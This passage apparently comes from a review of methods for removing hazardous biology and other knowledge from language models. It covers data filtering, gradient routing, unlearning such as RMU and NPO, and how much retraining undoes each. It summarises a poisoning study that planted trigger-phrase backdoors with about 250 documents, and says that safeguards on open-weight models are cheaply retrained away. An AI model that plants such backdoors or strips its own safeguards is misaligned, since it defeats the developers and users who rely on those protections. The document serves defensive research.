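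A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA". Deleting the reserved weights at first damaged performance on ordinary web text slightly more than on hazardous biology. The researchers repaired the model with a little ordinary text and then retrained it on two hazardous documents. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This test is more realistic than hiding labels at random because its labels were narrow in a systematic way.

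Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method blocks the signal as it passes backwards through the network, which also disturbs the updates to weights that should train normally. It also lets hazardous text change some weights that the developer will keep. Selective gradient masking computes all the updates, then discards those for weights that should not change. On text confidently labelled harmless, it switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

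The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. A conventional filter would need to catch 99.87% of the Spanish text to match that result. The share of information that leaked into the permanent weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is an easy target because it shares so little vocabulary with English, whereas dangerous and ordinary biology use many of the same words.

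In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the compute penalty, the share of the unfiltered model's training compute that could be cut while still matching the result. A penalty of 95% means a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% means a slowdown of about 100-fold.

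| Subject tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, because their training included more general text for the same compute.

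The strict filter seems to remove too much. Compared with the weak filter, it raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point and the penalty on neighbouring sciences by 60. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It damaged neighbouring sciences less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. A developer who wants to keep a model's knowledge of medicine might reasonably choose the weak filter.

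Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, gives each subject its own small removable module. When half of the labels were hidden, deleting the modules left the models about as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. GRAM was clearly better, but it still fell far short of full removal. Leaving half of the hazardous text unlabelled was still a serious problem at 800 million parameters, even though leakage was very low in the small Spanish models.

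*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, using labels that systematically miss some cases. The method adds removable parts to models after pretraining, so it can confine behaviour they learn later but not hazardous knowledge they already have.

### Can a large model learn from a few missed documents?

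Rathi and Radford worry that the benefit of filtering might rise with model size and then fall. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool.

A few hundred documents can change a model's behavior if they are designed to. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

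If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, filters would have to catch a larger share of hazardous documents as corpora grew. In the earlier example of a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous, a filter needs a recall above 97.5% to leave fewer than 250 hazardous documents. In a corpus a thousand times as large with the same share of hazardous documents, it would need a recall above 99.9975%, and no filter described so far comes close to that on real web text.

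The figure of 250 probably does not transfer to hazardous knowledge. The planted documents taught one simple association 250 times, using a phrase that had no competing meaning. Hazardous documents that a filter misses contain many different facts, most of which appear in only a few of them. The number of documents needed was about the same at every model size, so the experiment also doesn't show that larger models need fewer examples. It does show that a tiny share of the corpus can change a model, so a low percentage of missed hazardous text is not reassuring by itself.

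Experiments on facts give a better idea of how much repetition a model needs. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts. Their accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to each fact and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. Larger models may need fewer. Merullo and colleagues tested three models, and the two larger ones needed far less exposure to a fact than the smallest did before they represented it linearly, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

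If a few hundred mentions are enough for a model to learn a fact, the effect of a filter depends on how common the fact was before filtering. A filter with 95% recall would leave 500 mentions of a fact that had 10,000, which is probably enough. It would leave five mentions of a fact that had 100, which is probably too few. Filtering should therefore work best on obscure technical details, provided that the filter doesn't systematically miss the documents that contain them.

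However, a model does not always learn text that is repeated many times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the facts in them when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers attribute this to models' limited capacity, which goes to whatever reduces the overall error most. Below a critical share, memorising the biographies reduces the error less than using that capacity to learn the web text.

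The critical share falls as models grow, so a filter that leaves too little hazardous text for a small model to learn from may still leave enough for a large one. The shares in this experiment are far higher than any realistic residual, partly because small models had to memorise random details about hundreds of thousands of people. Gu and colleagues also found that models memorised more facts overall when they were trained on fewer biographies, each repeated more often. Many copies of one missed document may therefore be more dangerous than the same amount of text spread over many subjects, which is a good reason to remove duplicates before filtering.

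Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They added new tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, varying how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. In a simplified version of the experiment, small models learned a little from each rare example, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the same weights. Larger models had room to keep it until the next example. This result is probably the strongest support for Rathi and Radford's worry, because instructions for dangerous laboratory work are rare and complex.

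These findings don't contradict the growing slowdown. A larger model can learn more from the same missed text and still fall further behind an unfiltered model, which has much more hazardous text to learn from. Rathi and Radford used imperfect filters and saw no sign of the trend reversing in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, is more than 1,600 times as large. The missing experiment is to leave small, known amounts of text about one subject in otherwise filtered corpora, then train models of very different sizes on them.

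Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help if such a reversal occurred, because a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring systems more chances to detect it. This protection works only if the model writes down its reasoning and someone monitors it, which nobody can guarantee once the weights are public.

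## What happens as unlearning is pushed harder?

Moderate unlearning can bring a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge most of the way down to the level of random guessing, while its average score on general exams barely changes. Pushing harder removes little more of the hazardous knowledge and increasingly damages the model's other abilities, until it writes gibberish. Even moderate unlearning harms performance in subjects close to the target, such as ordinary virology. Part of the low score on the hazardous-knowledge test also seems to come from the model failing to process the questions, not from missing knowledge.

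Unlearning is easier to study than filtering because researchers can test many amounts of it on copies of one trained model. They can make each update stronger, make more updates, add more text to forget, or unlearn one thing after another. Studies often change two of these at once, which makes some results look more contradictory than they are.

### How the main methods work

Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set stands for the forget domain, and the retain set is a sample of harmless text. The method then changes the weights to minimise

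$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on keeping other abilities.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the model gives to a forget text $y$ after a prompt $x$, by minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This logarithm has no lower limit, so the updates continue at full strength long after the model has stopped producing the text.

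*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the forget text as the rejected answer and uses no preferred one. If $r$ is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

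Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, so NPO slows down by itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier reaches 0.02 once a 100-token passage has become $10^{20}$ times less likely, which means each token's probability has fallen by about 37%. A smaller $\beta$ delays this slowdown, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

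Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it alongside the WMDP questions. (This is a different Li from the one who ran the 4chan experiments.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

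where $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts of $L_f$ and $L_r$ tokens from the forget and retain sets. For each token $t$, $h(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation at the same layer of the original. The vector $u$ is a random direction, picked once at the start.

The first term pushes every activation on forget text towards the same meaningless point, $c\,u$, so later layers have nothing useful to work with. The steering coefficient $c$ sets how far away that point is. The second term penalises any change to activations on retain text, and the retain weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily. This weight often has to be large because the second term starts at zero while the first starts high. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$.

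### What a standard dose does

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, using biology papers and hacking-related documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The last column shows MT-Bench scores, which measure conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
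| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The models lost 82% to 89% of their above-chance score on hazardous biology and only 3% to 4% on MMLU (guessing scores 25% on both tests). On these numbers, RMU looks more effective than most of the filters, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

The subject scores are less flattering. Li and colleagues published the following for an early version of the method.

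| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology, but both models lost nearly all their knowledge of introductory virology. This loss is hard to see in the average MMLU score. If MMLU weighted its subjects equally, Zephyr's 29.5-point fall in virology would lower the overall score by only half a point.

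How far the damage spreads depends on the subject removed. When the researchers used the early method to remove physics from Zephyr, its mathematics score fell by about one point. When they removed law, its score on jurisprudence, a subject they meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. They chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage.

One remedy is to put ordinary biology in the retain set, but Li and colleagues, who had collected suitable papers, found that RMU worked better with retain text unlike the forget text. Similar text tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that with an easily distinguished retain set, RMU cut the average WMDP score from 54.7% to 28.4% and left MMLU at 56.9%. When the two sets were closely related, RMU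 cut the WMDP score only to 44.8%, and MMLU fell to 51.9%. In that harder setting, a modified method that disturbs only the features most relevant to the forget text cut the WMDP score to 37.7% and left MMLU at 52.5%. More than two-fifths of the original WMDP score above chance still remained.

### Stronger updates

Dang and colleagues varied RMU's steering coefficient, $c$. Larger values lowered WMDP scores faster and further, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. The same coefficient can have a large effect in one layer and almost none in another, because activations tend to grow in later layers. With $c = 6.5$, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr. From layer 11 on, activations were already larger than the target, the loss failed to converge, and the model forgot little.

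Their fix, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the size of the original activations. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr's biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for standard RMU, and its cybersecurity score to 26.5%, compared with 28.8%. MMLU fell to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. Standard RMU had lowered the two hazard scores by an average of 25 points and MMLU by 1.3. Adaptive RMU lowered the hazard scores by a further 3.7 points on average and MMLU by another 1.8. Part of that further drop took the biology score below the level of random guessing, where a lower score no longer means less knowledge.

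*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) has the clearest figures on how the effects change as unlearning is pushed harder. It lists results for RMU at a series of learning rates, which set the size of each update. One experiment aimed to remove some arithmetic skills and keep others.

| Learning rate (millionths) | Accuracy on skills to remove | Accuracy on skills to keep |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 86.8% | 87.5% |
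| 6 | 22.8% | 75.8% |
| 9 | 3.5% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 14.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 5.0% |

The lowest rate removed 64 points of the target skill and about 12 points of performance elsewhere. Raising the rate to 9 removed another 19 points of the target skill and another 24 elsewhere. Going from 9 to 20 removed the last 3.5 points of the target skill and another 38 elsewhere.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a curve like this has to flatten eventually. But a second experiment, on language, showed the same pattern in the loss, which can rise without limit. At the lowest rate, the loss on the text to keep rose by 0.14 for each unit it rose on the text to forget. Over the last increase in the rate, it rose by 3.9 for each unit, so further unlearning was doing more harm to the text to keep than to the text to forget.

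Raising the retain weight has the opposite effect. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) varied this weight in three models with up to 12 billion parameters and generally found that a larger weight preserved more ability but left more of the target in the model.

Small differences in effect between unlearning strengths can be noise. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports attempts to remove mathematical reasoning from a model that could solve 45 of 150 test problems. Unlearning at a low learning rate left it solving 41, and a high rate left it solving 28. Three runs at an intermediate rate, differing only in random seed, left it solving 37, 37 and 41, so one of them lowered the score no more than the low rate did.

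### More updates

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their benchmark is designed around copyright and privacy, not weapons, but unlike WMDP, it includes an example of what a perfectly unlearned model would look like. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on all the news articles and a second copy on all of them except the forget set. The second copy is the example of perfect unlearning. The scores below measure how closely the models' answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones.

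| Model | Questions on articles to forget | Questions on articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 49.0 | 45.4 |

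None of the eight methods came close to the second row. Gradient ascent with retain training removed roughly the right amount of knowledge but also removed half of what it should have kept. The gentlest version of NPO still removed 18% of the knowledge it should have kept, and less than half of what it was meant to remove.

Gradient ascent and NPO also collapsed suddenly. Lee and colleagues checked each model after every epoch (a full pass through the forget set) and stopped once its score on the retained articles fell below 55.0, so both methods must have dropped from at least 55.0 to zero within a single epoch. NPO's self-limiting updates did not prevent this without a retain loss, at least with the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here. Anyone unlearning with these methods would need to check the model far more often than once per epoch.

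*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such collapses happen because unlearning penalises common words along with the fact being removed. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", for example, only a few words are specific to the fact, but the loss also penalises the model on "when", "did" and "get". After enough updates, the model stops handling common words properly. RMU is more stable, partly because its forget loss has a fixed target that the activations can reach.

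*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses a better stopping rule than a fixed number of epochs. It stops unlearning biology once the model predicts biology text slightly worse than a model that never trained on it. This requires training a comparison model on data with the biology filtered out, which is affordable for small models but not for commercial ones.

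### Larger forget sets

Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and found that retained knowledge declined and was lowest at the largest size. The extra updates, rather than the extra text, may have caused this decline, because a forget set four times as large also means about four times as many updates per epoch.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, drew small random samples from the usual WMDP-Bio forget set of 600 documents. They made more passes over smaller samples to keep the number of updates roughly constant, so 30 documents got 20 passes instead of one. The results for the samples are averages over five draws.

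| Documents in the forget set | RMU: WMDP-Bio | RMU: MMLU | NPO: WMDP-Bio | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no unlearning) | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 600 | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| 60 | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| 30 | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |

Unlearning with 30 random documents worked about as well as with 600. The researchers call this a coreset effect, after the term for a small subset that can replace a full dataset. With RMU, even six documents were nearly enough if the model trained on them at least 70 times. More elaborate ways of choosing documents worked little better than random selection.

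For hazardous knowledge, the number of updates matters much more than the amount of text. This helps developers who have few examples of what to remove, though models unlearned on small samples sometimes regained the knowledge faster in later training. The result is also a little suspicious, because thirty papers can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about pathogens, so the method can't be deleting those answers one by one.

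Pal and colleagues traced much of the effect to vocabulary. They had a language model pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease from the sampled documents, then ran unlearning on those words alone. After 300 passes, this had most of the effect of using the full documents. A random 5% of the documents contained about 14% of the whole set's keywords, which may be why so few documents were needed.

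The models' output fits this explanation. The researchers gave the unlearned models two passages from the forget set, one on bacteria in urine samples and one on ways of delivering vaccines, and the models continued both with punctuation and fragments of words. Both passages cover ordinary medicine that a doctor might well want a model to understand.

### One request after another

A company may have to unlearn repeatedly, as people ask for their data to be removed or new hazards are discovered. Lee and colleagues simulated this by splitting the 3.3 million tokens into four parts and unlearning them in sequence. Retained knowledge tended to fall significantly with each request. This decline matters mainly for the methods with a retain loss, because in their main test, plain gradient ascent and NPO left no retained knowledge after one forget set of this size.

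The four requests also involved more text and more updates in total than a single request, so the experiment can't show whether splitting up the work is itself harmful. The initial fine-tuning that MUSE requires is another complication because, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), it makes models substantially worse at following instructions before any unlearning begins. A model weakened by fine-tuning may also be more fragile than one that learned the same material in pretraining. Repeated unlearning of hazardous subjects could turn out better or worse, and would be worth testing directly.

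### Over-unlearning

An unlearned model should resemble one that never saw the forget set. Pushing it further is over-unlearning, which common unlearning targets encourage. In the news experiment, the model that had never seen the articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them because some answers can be guessed, so a score of zero shows that unlearning has damaged the model.

WMDP has the same problem. Pal and colleagues and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) both treat 25%, the score for random guessing, as perfect unlearning. But always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never seen most of the hazardous text, scored 40% and 41%. That is about ten points higher than Zephyr after RMU. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but Zephyr was the stronger model before unlearning and should have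 been at least as good at using clues in the options. The most likely explanation is that RMU stops the model from understanding the question at all. If so, some of RMU's apparent advantage over filtering reflects damage to the model rather than extra safety.

Broken answers are the most visible symptom. Dang and colleagues show mathematically why RMU can cause them. Once activations on forget text are all near one random point, the scores for possible next tokens become partly random, and the model has little confidence in any of them. Other methods fail differently. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a paper on a competition entry, reports a model that answered a question about an email address with an endless string of sixes. The forget set was full of digits, and repeating one was an easy way to reduce the loss. The same model's score on 50 common-knowledge questions, such as the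 capital of France, fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

A subtler failure occurs when a harmless question contains a word from the forget set. *BLUR* (2025) tests for this by replacing wrong options in MMLU questions with such words. In one algebra question, it changes a wrong option from "2" to "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The correct answer stays the same, but some unlearned models answer incorrectly or at random.

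*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests models trained to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster on ten harmless questions that contain the word "Challenger". A model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent gave badly degraded answers throughout. A model trained to give a fixed reply inserted strings of "No" into six of the ten answers, but into only two when the word was in lower case. A model unlearned with NPO rarely produced gibberish, but twice brought up the disaster unprompted.

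MMLU misses most of this. Few of its questions contain a trigger word, and those that do have little effect on the average. It also checks only which of four letters the model gives the highest probability, so a model can score well without being able to write a sentence. In Li and colleagues' tests of older methods on Zephyr, SCRUB lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 51.2%, which looks like moderate damage, but it also lowered MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.43, close to the lowest possible score. A useful evaluation therefore needs written answers, separate scores for neighbouring subjects, and harmless questions that use the forget set's vocabulary.

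### Comparing methods at the same dose of forgetting

Unlearning methods differ greatly in how much they damage general ability for the same amount of forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) tunes several methods to almost identical WMDP scores near 25%. Three of them then scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, while a fourth, designed to resist relearning, scored 41.4%. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent combined with retain training lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score to 26.2%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 58.1% to 48.6%. The best new combination in that study scored 0.674 on a measure that combines forgetting and general ability, slightly below the 0.677 published for RMU, a method two years older.

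RMU does worse when the target is a set of individual facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests models with questions that require chaining several facts together. RMU preserved 99.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's general ability but did not effectively remove the target facts. The method that scored highest on the study's measure of forgetting reached 93%, but it halved general ability. No method tested did well on all three of forgetting, general ability and resistance to recovery. RMU may work better on hazardous biology because that subject has a more distinctive vocabulary than facts about ordinary people and places.

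### Removal or suppression?

These curves all measure how a model answers questions, so they can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it but can't use it.

Li and colleagues offered some evidence that unlearning removes knowledge. They trained linear probes to pick the correct WMDP answer from the activations of unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. But RMU scrambles activations, so the probes would probably fail even if the weights still held the knowledge.

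The way RMU works suggests that it suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. RMU changes the weights of only three layers. When it acts on layer 7 of Zephyr's 32, the weights after that layer stay the same, along with whatever knowledge they hold. The coreset effect also suggests suppression, because learning to scramble text that looks like biology takes far fewer examples than erasing thousands of facts. A LessWrong post states this view in its title, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites several studies in which further training brought unlearned knowledge back.

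Suppression may be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private and controls how customers fine-tune the model, which is the use Li and colleagues had in mind. It offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights and retrain them.

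## Does removing more make the removal harder to undo?

How developers remove knowledge seems to matter more than how much they remove. Models that never learned a subject take longer to teach than models that learned it and then unlearned it. With some methods, removing more makes the removal harder to undo, though this gain can level off while the damage to the model keeps growing. The protection is still weak, since the longest retraining runs in these studies each cost less than $100 in computing. No amount of filtering stops a model from using a document that someone gives it.

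### How researchers measure it

To put a number on tamper resistance, researchers retrain the model on text from the forget domain until it does as well there as an otherwise identical model from which they removed nothing. If $\ell(t)$ is the retrained model's loss on the subject after $t$ tokens, and $\ell^*$ is the untouched model's loss, the resistance is

$$T = \min\{t : \ell(t) \leq \ell^*\}.$$

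A measured $T$ is an upper limit on the number of tokens needed to undo the removal, because a more skilful attacker might need fewer. Some studies instead retrain every model by the same fixed amount and compare how much of the removed knowledge each regains. This shows which removal method resists retraining better, but not how much retraining it takes to undo each one.

### Filtering outlasts unlearning

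Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had consistently failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one update of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the biology papers they had used to build their keyword list. The filtered models resisted the retraining throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards. The test was demanding because these papers overlap with the WMDP questions. But it stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't give an exact value of $T$.

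The main competing method was circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to those it produced before. This scrambles the model's processing of that text. A second part of the training keeps the activations on harmless text unchanged.

Before retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. When the researchers retrained both kinds of model on general Wikipedia text, the hazardous knowledge quickly came back in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

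The study's strong and weak filters removed nearly the same share of documents, so comparing them can't show whether removing more makes the removal harder to undo. Retraining the publicly available model with the "extra weak" filter would be a much better test.

The durability also seems to apply to knowledge but not to propensities. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, the models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist the retraining longer than unfiltered ones. A model needs no particular facts to comply with a harmful request, so it may have little to relearn.

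In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering was harder to undo than unlearning with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had gone through RMU. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

Document filtering was only modestly harder to undo than RMU. Token removal was almost nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, which suggests that more thorough removal is harder to reverse. But token removal's advantage looked far larger before retraining, when the compute slowdown it caused was more than 200 times that from document filtering. As models grew, undoing each method took less retraining relative to pretraining, and this ratio fell fastest for RMU.

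Roland and colleagues gave every model the same retraining, about 0.5 million tokens on each removed subject. Filtering and their removable modules resisted this retraining about equally well, and both resisted it better than unlearning. The researchers chose this amount of data to represent an attacker with limited resources, and expected that even filtered models would partly recover the removed knowledge if retrained on much more.

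Filtering's advantage may also depend on the attack. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could vanish or reverse on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data keeps a model from learning it during pretraining but does nothing to stop the model from learning it later. Glarou and Jaggi tried to slow that later learning. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus, and after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of those documents to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered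 model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, suppression raised resistance to 20 times that of filtering alone, with almost no increase in general loss. RMU added little resistance at either model size, even when combined with filtering.

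Token filtering beat document filtering by a factor of about two in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, compared with nearly nine in Rathi and Radford's. Rathi and Radford's models were larger, which may explain some of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi also set their document filter to catch nearly every medical document, while Rathi and Radford used the threshold that maximised F1, which probably left more medical documents in. If the filter settings are the reason for the difference, a stricter document filter can recover some of the advantage of filtering tokens.

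Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of suppression, in one of the few studies to measure how tamper resistance changes with it. At first, stronger suppression made the models much harder to retrain and raised general loss only slightly. Beyond a certain strength, it was clearly over-removal, because general loss rose substantially while resistance barely changed. In larger models, resistance levelled off at a higher point, and general loss rose less for the same resistance.

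A large effect before retraining was a poor sign of resistance to retraining. In one comparison at 113 million parameters, the researchers changed only whether suppression and ordinary training shared the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of past updates. Sharing them raised the model's loss on medical papers by 11.0, compared with 0.5 when they were separate. Yet the two models were almost equally hard to retrain, needing 1.62 and 1.66 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology by 25.6, compared with 0.6, so a developer who judged the two models only by their medical scores would have picked the worse one.

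### Noise as a dose

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows even more clearly that two models can behave alike but differ in how hard the removal is to undo. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to be removed, and an ideal comparison model on English alone. They then used distillation to train two more models to copy the comparison model's outputs. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

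Both copies ended up with nearly the same outputs as the model that was never trained on Korean. When the researchers retrained them on Korean, the copy that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. The copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the comparison model. Training a model that has some knowledge to almost perfectly match the outputs of a model that lacks it therefore doesn't remove the knowledge.

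This suggests a way to make unlearning last, which is to unlearn the subject and then distil the result into a fresh network. The fresh network copies the good behaviour without inheriting the hidden knowledge, but training it costs a lot. To make the cost adjustable, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

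Here $\theta$ is the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the dose. The unlearned model is unchanged when $\alpha$ is 0 and becomes a random network when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. Higher values made the model harder to retrain, but repairing it took more computation. When the target was Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. When the target was multiplication and division, meaningful gains began only at about 0.55.

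At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation retraining would take and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This saves computation and labelling only for a developer who already has a trained model and would otherwise retrain from scratch. A developer who knows before pretraining what to remove would do better to filter the data, if a good classifier exists. The method takes the least extra computation for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones, since they would only have to unlearn the subject first.

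The repair also stopped once a model regained 95% of the unlearned model's performance on what it was meant to keep, so some loss was part of the design. In a more realistic test, the researchers used an $\alpha$ of 0.25 to remove WMDP's hazardous subjects from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model became harder to retrain, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the drop to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

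### Protein models that recover for about $80

The best evidence on the effect of filtering out more data comes from protein language models. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using a common design called ESM-2. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data at four levels, from 0.11% to 4.8% of all sequences.

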